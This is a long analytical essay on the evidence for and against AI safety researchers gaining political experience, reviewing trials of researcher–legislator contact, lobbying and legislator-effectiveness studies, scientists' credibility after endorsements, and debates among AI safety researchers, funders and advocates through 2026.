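Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known trial in the US Congress, reported in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. They recruited 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and randomly divided both groups. Trained staff asked one group of offices what they were working on in child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who had studied it. The other offices received publicly available research materials, and nobody lobbied either group of offices.

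Over the next six months, 23.3 per cent more of the offices in the first group introduced a bill that referred to research evidence, Crowley and colleagues report. One of the trial's designers later described this as 23 per cent more bills, in Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), but the result refers to the number of offices, not bills. About 65 per cent of all the offices introduced such a bill, so the difference between the groups is between about 6 and 11 offices, depending on whether the 23.3 per cent is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. The first group also valued research 7 per cent more as a way to understand issues, but no more as a direct basis for policy or as support in an argument.

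A bill that cites a study isn't necessarily a better bill, and the trial didn't measure whether any of the bills passed. The trial's leaders were also testing their own programme. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports similar results for substance abuse, human trafficking and state legislation, but a test by people with no stake in the programme would be more convincing.

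The programme started from what each office already wanted to do, so the trial is much stronger evidence for having AI researchers help an office with a bill it is already writing than for having them ask for a ban. The trial also didn't include rival experts paid to tell the same offices the opposite.

The researchers' half of the trial comes closest to testing the advice in this debate. Some researchers got training and help in dealing with Congress, while the rest took a standard course. By the end, the second group knew less about lobbying rules, had less faith that working with policymakers would improve their research, and worked with them less. The first group improved on the first two measures and kept up their contact with policymakers. This gives some experimental support to the idea that political contact helps research, but the evidence is the researchers' own opinions, and nobody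 compared the research they later produced. The researchers also got any benefit without leaving their jobs.

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention in Brazil to a 45-minute talk about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Such letters cost little, and earlier trials had found that they work. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 per cent of towns in the control group were sending the letters, and a mayor's attendance raised the chance that a town was doing so by 10 percentage points.

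Most of the invited mayors stayed away, so each invitation raised the chance by only about 4 percentage points, or one extra town for every 26 mayors invited. That is still a very good result for a short talk. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, participants gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a study's results. After seeing the results, about three quarters changed their estimates.

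A Brazilian mayor can decide alone to send letters, and no company loses money when he does, whereas a senator can't license AI models alone, and nobody has run a trial of a licensing law that a researcher could show her. The result probably carries over best to small gaps in the law that nobody is defending. The omission of AI developers from whistleblower laws, which some congressional offices hadn't known about, may have been such a gap. An experienced local presenter, not the researchers, gave the talk to the mayors, at an event held by their own association.

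In one experiment concerning AI, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got expert information, others got a story, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. The researchers counted clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, as engagement. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories work better.

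*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that they sent the emails in late 2021 and that one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competition. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond.

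This is encouraging for a small group with no contacts, because emails cost almost nothing and writing them doesn't require years in politics. But the percentages are relative. If 3 per cent of control offices had clicked, a 34 per cent increase would bring the figure to about 4 per cent. A click is also much weaker evidence of influence than a vote, and in 2021 legislators heard much less about AI from companies than they do now.

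Evidence about policymakers' opinions on AI is thin too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' views, which covered 690 local officials. Studies of arguments about AI risk have mostly surveyed people who aren't policymakers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how different safety arguments shifted their views, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at an event at Harvard. The Harvard study also compares two earlier polls on the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. About 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in 2023, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. An argument that persuades one audience may therefore not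 persuade another, and the responses of people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are a poor guide to how a busy senator would respond.

### What lobbyists are paid for

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed former congressional staffers who had become lobbyists, and found that a lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent when the senator she had once worked for left office. Knowledge of how Congress works should keep its value for years after a senator leaves, so the drop suggests that part of the value of political experience comes from knowing powerful people and is lost when they leave.

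A lobbyist's knowledge of Congress does not change when a senator they are connected to leaves office, so the fall in revenue is a good measure of what the connection was worth. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the fall at about $182,000 a year for a lobbyist with median revenue. Revenue was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The fall was 36 per cent for lobbyists whose senator sat on the Finance Committee. The departure of a House member made little difference on average, but revenue fell 35 per cent when the member sat on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. These estimates are based on 88 lobbyists who lost a senator and 145 who lost a House member.

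The average lobbyist who lost a senator as a contact therefore kept about three-quarters of her revenue. Some of that revenue must have come from her other contacts, which the study doesn't count, and some from her skill, but nobody knows how much came from each. Revenue is also different from influence, since clients may pay for access that changes nothing.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to the politicians she gave money to, and as an expert if she worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on defence. Both connections and expertise brought in more money, but connections more consistently. When Congress suddenly took an interest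 in an issue, specialists in it didn't earn more, and generalists started lobbying on it instead.

This last result should worry a researcher who expects her knowledge to become more valuable as Congress turns its attention to AI. But an "expert" here is only someone who sticks to a few subjects, and a generalist can't learn to evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities in a month. Large lobbying firms employ few people with technical training, even when they lobby on biotechnology or nuclear energy, but this may be because their clients prefer to send their own engineers.

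Bertrand and colleagues found that politicians mostly deal with lobbyists from their own party, but that among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, a larger share of experts than of non-experts came from the other party. An AI safety group that can't afford well-connected lobbyists in both parties might therefore get further with a specialist whom both trust. That specialist would face an awkward choice about political donations, because a donation is the kind of tie the study used to identify useful connections, but it could later keep her from getting a government job.

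AI companies and well-funded safety groups can afford to hire former staffers as soon as they leave Congress. A researcher who works for one senator for two years may lose much of what she gained if that senator leaves office at the next election. Former aides to the Republican senators who lost in November 2026 now have less to offer a lobbying firm than they did in October.

### Whether earlier experience makes better legislators

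Political scientists at the Center for Effective Lawmaking score every member of Congress since the 1970s on 15 measures. They explain in The Hill that the scores combine how many bills a member introduces, how far the bills get, and how substantial they are.

Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?*, compared these scores with similar ones for legislators in 46 states between 1989 and 2018. Members who had been highly effective in a professional state legislature, where sessions are long and staff are plentiful, did better in Congress. Other states have citizen legislatures, which meet for short periods, pay little and provide few staff. According to Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership*, members from these legislatures did worse in Congress than members who had never served in a state legislature,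 apparently because they brought the wrong habits with them.

Evidence from the states is weaker. In *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness*, Hansen and Treul (2024) asked whether legislators with a background in law, government or politics, or who had held office before, got more bills through the 50 state legislatures. The results were mixed. Among occupations, only lawyers seemed to do better than their colleagues.

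It is also hard in these comparisons to separate the effect of experience from the traits of the people who seek it. Thomsen, Treul and colleagues (2025) found in *Legislative Effectiveness, Progressive Ambition, and Electoral Success* that effective state lawmakers were more likely to reach Congress, mainly because they were more ambitious for higher office. An ambitious and capable person might have done well in Congress without serving in a state legislature first. The same problem would affect any comparison between AI researchers who went into politics and those who stayed in research.

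Few researchers will hold office, so the evidence on staff is more relevant to most of them. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) concludes that experienced staff help most in the offices of new members and committee chairs. Keeping an office's most experienced aide also seems to help more than raising the staff's average experience. This gives researchers who become congressional aides a reason to stay, and the many new members arriving in January 2027 could use experienced staff. But a researcher who comes straight from a laboratory, however much she knows about AI, is as inexperienced in legislative work as the aides these offices already have.

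The scores miss some of what a technical person might contribute, including oversight of agencies and companies, as a researcher acknowledges in the Niskanen Center's *Can we make legislators more effective*. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with a scientific or technical education serve as trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. If such a legislator talked a colleague out of a bad amendment on AI, the scores would give neither of them credit. The scores also treat an AI bill that a rich industry opposes much like any other substantial bill, so a high score doesn't show that a legislator could pass such a bill.

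### What taking sides costs a scientist

Researchers who enter politics may also lose some of the trust that makes people listen to them. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested this with 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half read a summary of the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president, and the rest read about the journal's new page design. The table gives the endorsement's effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

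| Belief | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

A fall of 0.85 would take a Trump supporter with average trust in *Nature* to about the bottom fifth of the group. A fall of 0.13 is barely noticeable in one person, but it was a loss of trust in scientists who had endorsed nobody. Of the effects on Biden supporters, only the first was statistically significant. The endorsement also changed behaviour. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37 per cent of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement didn't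 noticeably change participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This could be bad for AI researchers, since most people don't know their politics and would be surprised to learn that a research institute had endorsed a candidate. But few people would hear about such an endorsement, whereas participants in the experiment were shown one and answered questions minutes later.

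Advocating a policy seems to damage scientists' credibility much less than endorsing a candidate does. Zhang cites an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility when they advocated a policy. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, also summarises evidence that scientists can call for widely accepted measures, such as reducing carbon dioxide emissions, without losing the public's trust. It mentions exceptions for some more specific proposals, such as building nuclear power plants.

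Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists may seem less credible when they acknowledge their values. The effect depended on whether the audience shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion fitted them, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy or only assessing the evidence. The paper adds that scientists may have an ethical duty to be open about their values anyway.

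If these results apply to AI, a researcher can probably ask for incident reporting without much damage. Asking for a worldwide ban is riskier because far more people dispute it. All of these experiments measured what members of the public thought of a scientist they had just read about. A congressional aide who has dealt with a researcher for two years has much better evidence of her honesty, and no experiment has tested how such an aide would react to an endorsement. A company's lobbyists could also make sure the aide heard about the endorsement.

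### Why nobody has tested the advice directly

A direct test would have to compare safety researchers who gained political experience with similar researchers who didn't. Those who choose politics are probably already more sociable, more ambitious or less happy in research, so their later success or failure may have little to do with what they learned in politics. Few researchers have gained this experience, and many who work in government can't describe what they did. The results that matter most, such as a law that prevents a disaster, are rare, take years and involve many people.

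Random assignment would solve the first problem. Researchers wouldn't accept random assignment to a career, but many might accept a lottery for a paid three-month placement in a legislative office or on an issue campaign. Those who lost would spend the same number of hours on a course about politics. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of practice from that of study.

The trial would then have to measure an outcome common enough to compare between groups. The table gives rough sample sizes for a trial with two equal groups, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The success rates are invented.

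| Outcome | Effect of the placement | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff's rating of a policy memo | Half a standard deviation | About 130 |
| An office asks the researcher for further help | Rises from 30% to 50% | About 180 |
| An office puts the researcher's wording into a bill | Rises from 5% to 10% | About 860 |
| The researcher's wording becomes law | Rises from 1% to 2% | About 4,600 |

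Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of about 258 full-time governance researchers and advocates in the United States. A trial could therefore use the first two outcomes, especially if it also recruited alignment researchers, but it could never be large enough to use the last.

Six months after the placements, the organisers could send both groups to brief randomly chosen congressional offices on the same one-page proposal. Professional lobbyists with no background in AI would take the proposal to a third set of offices. If the lobbyists did best, the field should hire more of them and let its researchers keep doing research. If the researchers from the placements did best, technical knowledge and political practice would seem to work well together. Staff in neighbouring offices talk to each other, so the organisers would have to keep the three sets apart, perhaps by putting each state's whole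 delegation in the same set.

The same trial could test the fear that politics makes people less honest. Before the briefings, each researcher would privately write down how likely she thought various AI disasters were. Observers who didn't know which group she belonged to would then compare these estimates with what she told the staff. A year later, other scientists could judge her research without knowing whether she had won the lottery.

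Even a well-run trial would provide better evidence on three months in politics than on ten years, and the results would take about two years. It would also leave the offices somewhat less willing to cooperate afterward. A smaller trial with state legislators would cost less and carry less risk, and far more state legislators are available.

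## How technical researchers and policy workers have responded

Since nobody has tested the advice, researchers have had to judge it from arguments and their own experience. Most of their writing about it is on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A popular post there shows only what active users think. Surveys also reach people who rarely post, but only those willing to answer. Hiring, spending and job changes are stronger evidence because they require people to give something up.

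### The aversion to politics

In February 2007, Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which became one of LessWrong's best-known essays. He argued that people reason badly about politics because being on the wrong side of a political argument could get their distant ancestors killed. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*, repeats his comparison of arguments to soldiers. Once people have chosen a side, they feel they must support every argument for it, and criticising a bad one feels like treason.

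Yudkowsky's advice was mainly for writers, who he said should avoid examples from current politics when making a point about science or rationality. He said he wasn't telling people to be apolitical, but the essay may have had that effect anyway, according to Andrew Critch's *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021). Critch, an AI safety researcher, found 32 LessWrong posts with scores of at least 32 that cited the essay. This shows that the essay was widely known, though some of those posts may have cited it to disagree.

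Critch thought that people who doubted their ability to stay sensible about politics might stop thinking about it. With less practice, they would get worse at it, and their community would increasingly attract people who disliked the subject. At least five people he respected had told him they found it hard to think about topics their friends or colleagues disagreed with them about.

### Critch and Christiano

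Critch was most interested in what happens when many powerful AI systems serve many people and organisations with different aims. He had found it harder to interest LessWrong's readers in this than to interest conscientious AI researchers elsewhere.

He thought this was partly deliberate. Influential members of the community had avoided asking whose values AI would serve, because they feared the question would make companies and governments fight over the answer. Yudkowsky felt that Elon Musk had destroyed a fragile sense of common purpose. Critch replied that companies and governments were now competing openly, so keeping quiet no longer achieved anything.

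He had once shared the aversion. When he said as a graduate student that AI might threaten humanity's existence, other students would ask who got to decide how safe it should be. They rarely returned to the threat, so he learned to resist such questions. After he came to think the questions mattered, other people concerned about extinction resisted them as he had.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, thought Critch was conflating two activities. One is studying how conflicts unfold and how they stop everyone from getting what they all want, and the other is trying to change who holds power. Christiano thought the alignment community did a lot of the studying. He guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of its work concerned several AIs or several parties, compared with less than 2 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. He agreed that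 the community mostly avoided trying to shift power. He avoided it deliberately himself, because he preferred work that would leave everyone better off.

Critch answered that the right comparison was with the people who would shape AI's future, not with the average AI researcher. He said these people were unusually good at shifting power, and he thought his community looked down on them for it. He suspected that many of its members were afraid of being manipulated, so they disliked seeing anyone act to gain power and came to avoid thinking about power at all.

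Christiano thought this plausibly explained why people avoid doing politics, but less so why they would avoid studying it. He was happy for others to do plenty of politics, but he worried that people outside the community were under strong social pressure to turn every discussion of alignment into one about who should be in charge. He wanted to defend getting better at alignment as a separate project that might need a lot of investment.

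Neither Critch nor Christiano had measured anything, and Christiano's 10 to 20 per cent includes technical work such as designing AIs that can bargain with each other. People can do that work for years without meeting a legislator, so his distinction helps explain how a community can think constantly about arms races and still lack political experience. The two also disagreed less in practice than it seemed. Critch hoped that about ten people would go to work for Christiano, and Christiano later took the government post at the AI Safety Institute and appeared in a campaign advertisement.

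Another technical researcher, commenting on *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, gave a simpler reason for staying out: the world had to solve both alignment and the question of how competing groups would use AI, but the researcher had nothing intelligent to say about the second. Someone else advised Critch to write "bargaining" instead of "power", because many readers would dismiss an argument about "power" without reading it. Such a reaction would give some support to the claim that power dynamics are a blind or blurry spot.

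*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* objects to political skill itself, at least when people use it to win power struggles. It argues that people who try to control others provoke resistance, which makes them more worried and leads them to seek still more control. It advises the field to rely on the growing number of people who will be alarmed by AI's progress. This is a good reason not to try to take over a party or an agency, but a much weaker reason not to spend a year helping a senator's office with a bill.

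### Whether LessWrong neglects governance

In April 2025, Seehrich and Schmidt asked in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* why LessWrong gave so little attention to governance and outreach. They thought even well-aligned AI might gradually take away people's influence over the economy and government. They also mentioned ControlAI's early success with British parliamentarians, which had surprised people in AI safety.

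One commenter disputed that there was any neglect, having sorted a sample of posts tagged "AI" and judged 34 per cent clearly relevant to governance, with another 12 per cent uncertain. Another participant, going by the titles in the same list, counted only 12 to 15 per cent. Judging from the percentages, the list had about 33 posts, so they disagreed about roughly seven. The larger figure included posts that were relevant to policy but not mainly about it.

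Others agreed there was neglect and tried to explain it. One thought that people with good political instincts would avoid commenting on LessWrong, because users there are expected to say what is true even when it does harm, while politics rewards leaving things out. Someone replied by citing ControlAI and Orpheus's meetings in Congress as signs that honesty can work. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, blamed a shortage of advanced training and the small number of technical people willing to reconsider their careers.

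One explanation, from a friend of one of the writers, is that many of the most competent people had already moved into governance or outreach, where they had little use for the approval of LessWrong's readers. If that is right, the forum is a poor guide to the whole question, because researchers who follow the advice tend to leave it.

The two communities can be equally ignorant of each other. A lawyer in the discussion described asking a panel on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Most of the experts had never heard of it.

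Seehrich and Schmidt also quoted the strongest evidence of change among technical researchers, MIRI's update for 2024. MIRI had worked mainly on alignment since its early years, but it said in the update that its new focus was informing policymakers and the public. It had concluded that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. MIRI gave up its main work for outreach, which goes much further than endorsing policy work, though it is also more pessimistic than most of the field.

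### Who counts as being in politics

Policy workers have argued about whether policy research counts as political experience. Green-Lowe said that the median person at RAND or at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, writes academic-style papers about policies that somebody might adopt and is not "in politics". He advised anyone looking for political expertise to find people who had worked on campaigns, served in government or led advocacy groups.

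He made this point during a dispute about funders. In mid-2025, he searched the public profiles of staff at five grantmakers that provide most of the money for AI safety, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Longview Philanthropy. He counted people as political experts if they had spent several years in politics or government and had tried to persuade others to adopt a political position. Only one person clearly qualified. Five cases were uncertain, including posts Longview had not yet filled, and he counted each as half an expert and half a researcher. Ten more people had minor experience, and he counted each as 15 per cent of an expert.

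His total was the equivalent of 5 political experts and 19 researchers. The ratio depends heavily on the five uncertain cases, but researchers outnumber political experts however one counts them:

| How the five uncertain cases count | Political experts | Researchers | Researchers per political expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half, as Green-Lowe did | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| All as political experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
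| All as researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |

Green-Lowe noticed that the field also had three to four governance researchers for every advocate, and suspected that grantmakers were funding people like themselves. The two ratios aren't enough to prove this, because grantmakers may have received more good proposals for research, and US tax law makes it harder for private foundations to pay for lobbying. Green-Lowe also had a personal grievance, since several of these funders had declined to keep CAIP open.

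He sent a draft to all five grantmakers a week before he published it. Some corrected factual errors, but he said none answered his main criticism. One grant manager warned that public complaints like his could make politically experienced people less willing to take jobs with these funders. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the funders had hired so few such people before he complained.

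The fullest defence of Open Philanthropy came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was not speaking for the organisation. He said Open Philanthropy had helped to set up CSET, often consulted people with policy experience and worked closely with many of them. Its relevant teams had only about ten people, and he thought requiring political experience would exclude too many good candidates. He also thought clever people usually learn a new field quickly, and that specialists often insist on the field's bad habits. In his experience, people with more political experience had, if anything, made more mistakes.

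A reader who knew the research on intelligence and job performance replied that Habryka's claim went well beyond that research. Others argued that politics is an exception to his rule. Scientists can often check a claim easily, they said, but someone new to Washington has to know who dislikes whom and can learn this only from a person they trust. A critic of Open Philanthropy recalled wincing through most of a ten-minute account of its work in Washington, but didn't say what the organization had done, so nobody else could judge the criticism.

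Green-Lowe distrusted outside advice for a different reason. He believed many of the funders' advisers were junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who had recently moved to Washington. A grantmaker can also ignore an outsider's advice without consequence, but has to go on working with a manager who disagrees. He therefore wanted funders to have political experts on staff.

Funders have moved a little in Green-Lowe's direction. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it decided not to fund CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. The Open Philanthropy hire came before his essays, so they can't have caused it, but it is still better evidence that a major funder saw a gap than anything in the discussion.

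### What surveys of the field show

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists in early 2024. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of them called themselves conservative, which is at most about seven of the roughly 375 people who answered the two surveys. The rest included moderates and libertarians as well as people on the left. The respondents were volunteers and the figure combines the two groups, but neither limitation is likely to hide a large number of conservatives.

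The AI safety field has few people who could work for a Republican office. AE Studio spent months meeting Republican policymakers and found them receptive when its staff approached them as people who shared their values. Some of the policymakers, after learning how little anyone understands about how AI models work internally, began proposing measures themselves, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute. AE Studio concluded that the field needed more genuine conservatives to explain AI to lawmakers, and warned others against pretending to be conservative. This account relies on AE Studio's own impressions, and the company also urged the government to fund neglected approaches to alignment, which it works on itself.

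AI safety leaders increasingly say that politics matters. Another survey in 2024 asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes. They mainly complained that it was too insular and that its arguments were too theoretical, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. By February 2026, leaders surveyed for the Summit on Existential Security named advocacy, policy and governance as the field's top priorities. But summit participants are not typical researchers, and leaders who rank advocacy first can still hope that others will do the work.

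Segerie used the summit survey in a 2026 essay to argue that the field now lacks political will more than ideas. He also quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had guessed that the risk of AI taking over was about 45 per cent if companies carried on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people at each trying to add safety measures. Greenblatt had guessed that a strong international agreement that slowed AI down might cut the risk to 7 per cent. He replied to Segerie that he now expected a smaller benefit, and his newer figure was about 19 per cent. That would still be a very large reduction, but it would come from the whole agreement, which one researcher's work in politics would make only slightly more likely.

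A sceptical reader doubted that companies already knew enough to be safe, but still thought that a decent share of researchers outside the top tier should move towards advocacy if they were good at it and had the opportunity.

### Electoral politics and the 2028 primaries

On LessWrong in 2026, people more often argued about which kind of politics to try. Kuperman's *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) challenged readers who agreed with Yudkowsky that the world needs a treaty but thought elections were pointless. Kuperman asked how they expected to get the treaty without a political movement. He argued that public support would not be enough, because Congress often ignores it. Most Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. Regulators did not ban the most common kind of asbestos until 2024, decades after scientists had shown that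 it causes cancer.

The first person to reply to Kuperman asked whom he was arguing with, noting that people had already published appeals for Bores and Wiener, ControlAI and MIRI were lobbying politicians, and individuals had sent the White House comments on its AI plan. Kuperman said he had certainly met people who thought politics was too hard to predict to be worth trying. Both could be right, since a few organisations can be very active while most readers do nothing.

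Kuperman proposed that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of the field, should run for president in 2028. A commenter objected that if persuading whoever was going to win anyway had a 10 per cent chance of success and electing an outsider had a 1 per cent chance, the field should choose persuasion. Kuperman answered that it could do both, and that politicians would not listen until a campaign had shown them that voters cared. The objection is stronger if the two approaches compete for the same money and staff, as they probably would. Moskovitz's candidacy would also make it harder for the groups he funds to be seen as nonpartisan.

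In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), Seth Herd made a case that doesn't depend on one candidate. He expected every candidate in the general election to sound cautious about AI because the public dislikes it, so voters would have to identify the sincere ones in the primaries. A president could slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and much of the forecast probability of transformative AI fell in the 2029–2033 term. That left until the end of 2027 to find suitable candidates or change the minds of existing ones. In 2025, Richardson had urged supporters to practise before that race began.

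One commenter objected that people who dislike AI don't necessarily vote on the issue. In a poll the commenter cited, about a third of voters named the economy as their top issue and 7 per cent named immigration, while AI didn't register. About half either didn't care which party was better on AI or saw no difference. The commenter also said that presidents constantly meet groups who think their own issue matters most, and learn to ignore them, so advocates would do better to start with harms that have already happened.

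Herd conceded that AI did not yet matter much to voters, and said he should have made his argument conditional. If AI cost many people their jobs or caused more serious incidents, opinion could change as fast as it did before the COVID lockdowns. AI would only need to matter to voters about as much as immigration to influence what candidates said and whom they hired. Midterm polls four months later still showed AI far below immigration as a top issue.

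Another commenter went through the likely candidates, using prediction-market odds from that summer:

| Possible candidate | Chance of becoming president | Record on AI, according to the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| J.D. Vance | 22% | Expects AI to be very important, but tends to dismiss safety concerns |
| Marco Rubio | 13% | Has said almost nothing about it |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 13% | Proposes to halt new data centres, but calls AI a bubble |
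| Jon Ossoff | 11% | Pressed the White House to require screening of DNA orders |
| Gavin Newsom | 9% | Vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 |

None of the 10 to 20 leading contenders clearly combined a good chance of winning, concern about extinction and reluctance to race with China. The commenter put the chance that an unknown would beat all of them at less than 20 per cent. The field would therefore have a better chance of teaching one of them about AI over the next two years than of finding its own candidate. That would require people whom the contenders' staff already trust, and few AI researchers have that relationship with any of them.

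### A broader coalition

In spring 2026, Transformer reported a call for the AI safety field to ally with people who have more ordinary worries about AI. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, accused the AI safety community of "anti-politics". He said that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that the result would reflect whichever organised groups took part. On this view, the community's arguments will never match the industry's money without allies who care about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres.

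The field had not drawn crowds on its own. A protest in San Francisco that March to get AI companies to stop racing attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a poll, every demographic group had ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thought a popular movement would end up abandoning the issue of extinction, because the measures that excite the public do little to prevent it. He thought the field's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he feared that a badly run movement could damage both. The Center for AI Safety faced this risk in 2025, when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the public. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down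 the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

The November results partly supported both men's views. Opposition to data centres attracted voters, as McCoy expected, but the candidates who benefited mostly said little about superintelligence. An experienced organiser would try to settle in advance what each ally would refuse to trade away, as Revanur says Encode has done for itself.

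### Signing and acting

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. That is over four times the combined number of governance researchers and advocates Green-Lowe had counted in the United States. The letter is much better evidence than any forum thread that people who build AI are worried about its pace. But signing a letter takes only a few minutes, and employees who share that worry can still disagree about what a law should say.

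Far fewer have done anything more demanding, such as giving money to federal campaigns or, like some of OpenAI's staff, objecting to Brockman's planned donation. Some people have changed careers. Segerie says that about 150 of the roughly 400 people who trained at ML4Good, a programme he founded, now work in AI safety, including some at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Fewer than 150 entered government, since some of them do technical research. Segerie also has an interest in the programme looking successful.

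By these measures, a small minority of researchers have become politically active, mostly as donors, and many more have signed statements. The statements can still be useful if somebody takes them to a legislator. An advocate could use 1,100 names from inside the industry as García Martínez uses the signatories of the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, but would also need a specific request and the patience to return several times.

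Employees know more than she does about how their companies test models. Signatories who want to do more could tell a congressional office which safety tests a law should require of their employers, after checking what their contracts allow them to disclose.
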